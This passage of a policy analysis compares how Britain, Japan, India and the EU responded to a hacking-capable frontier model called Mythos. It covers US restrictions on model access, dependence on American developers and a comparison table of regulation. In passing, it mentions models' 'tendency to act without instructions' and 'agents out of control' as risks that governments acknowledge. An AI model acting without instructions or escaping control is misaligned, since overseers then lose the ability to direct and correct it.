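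Accounts of the reason vary slightly. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the administration wanted to make sure the models were secure before sharing them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an official who also wanted time to secure American systems. That would give American defenders a head start over British ones, who often run the same software. Withholding the models from AISI was also strange, because its test in April had provided some of the best independent evidence about what Mythos could do.

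The British government reacted mildly, saying that the two countries were working closely and that no country could tackle these risks alone, though some officials complained to the Financial Times about a "wider protectionist shift". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more generally. On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about its permanence, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

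### Dependence or ideology?

Dependence on American suppliers explains some of this behavior better than views about regulation do. Britain and the EU disagree about AI law, yet both needed the consent of American companies, and in effect the White House, to examine models that might be used against them. The EU negotiated for months, while Britain got access to Mythos early but went without some newer models for several weeks in the autumn. Japanese banks and Indian payment companies wanted access too. In an April speech, Kendall argued that Britain needed more control and leverage over AI and should back more of its own technology companies (Caithness Business, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, 2026). The EU's exclusion from Mythos led to similar calls for a European model.

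Dependence may also explain why Britain complained so quietly. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so a minister who angers the developers or Washington could lose that access. That gives the government a practical reason to avoid imposing duties on AI companies, whatever it thinks of regulation. The EU imposed such duties and waited longer than Britain for Mythos, but two cases are too few to show that the law caused the delay, especially since American officials opposed sharing the model with any foreign government.

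But dependence doesn't explain why hacking in particular worried these governments. A country that relies on foreign models should be just as uneasy about the biological information those models can provide or their tendency to act without instructions. Also, the United States makes the leading models and was at least as alarmed about hacking as anyone else.

The timing suggests that governments were responding to demonstrated capability, since those with different views on regulation reacted in similar ways. British, Japanese and Indian officials all acted within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and the EU began seeking access at about the same time. But these reactions weren't independent, because most of the governments were relying on Anthropic's account or AISI's test, and American officials were talking to them. Some of the similarity may come from alarm spreading between governments.

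Views about regulation seem to have mattered more in deciding whom each government was willing to burden. The EU put duties on developers, India put them on banks, and Japan asked its banks to plan. All of them gave responsibility for hacking to bodies that already dealt with computer security or finance, as the United States mostly had. But in the public statements and reports described here, none of the three light-touch governments cited China as a reason to take hacking seriously, though diplomatic caution may partly explain this.

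| | United Kingdom | Japan | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI safety law | Promised but never introduced | Promotion law of 2025, without penalties | Voluntary guidelines of 2025 | Binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice |
| Main bodies dealing with AI-enabled hacking | AISI, the NCSC and the security minister | Financial Services Agency | CERT-In; the Reserve Bank for financial firms | The Commission for the AI Act; ENISA for cybersecurity |
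| Threat described | Criminals, hostile states and, later, agents out of control | An attack that spreads through the financial system | Cheap, automated attacks, especially on finance | Cyber offense as one of four systemic risks |
| China named as the threat | No, though one minister cited "hostile states" | No | No | No |
| Cyber-specific step | Scans of government systems; amendment to a cyber bill | Working group and plans for shutting systems down | Security advisory; compulsory assessments for financial firms | Developers must assess cyber offense; ENISA tests models |
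| Who has to comply | Nobody yet under the amendment | Nobody | Banks and other regulated financial firms | Developers of the most capable models |
| Other AI dangers accepted | Biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | None in the response to Mythos | Several in the guidelines, including loss of control | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, manipulation |
| Access to restricted American models in 2026 | Early, interrupted in September, restored in October | Government and largest banks seeking Mythos in May | Some financial firms still waiting for Mythos in June | An OpenAI cyber model in May; Mythos 5 by September |
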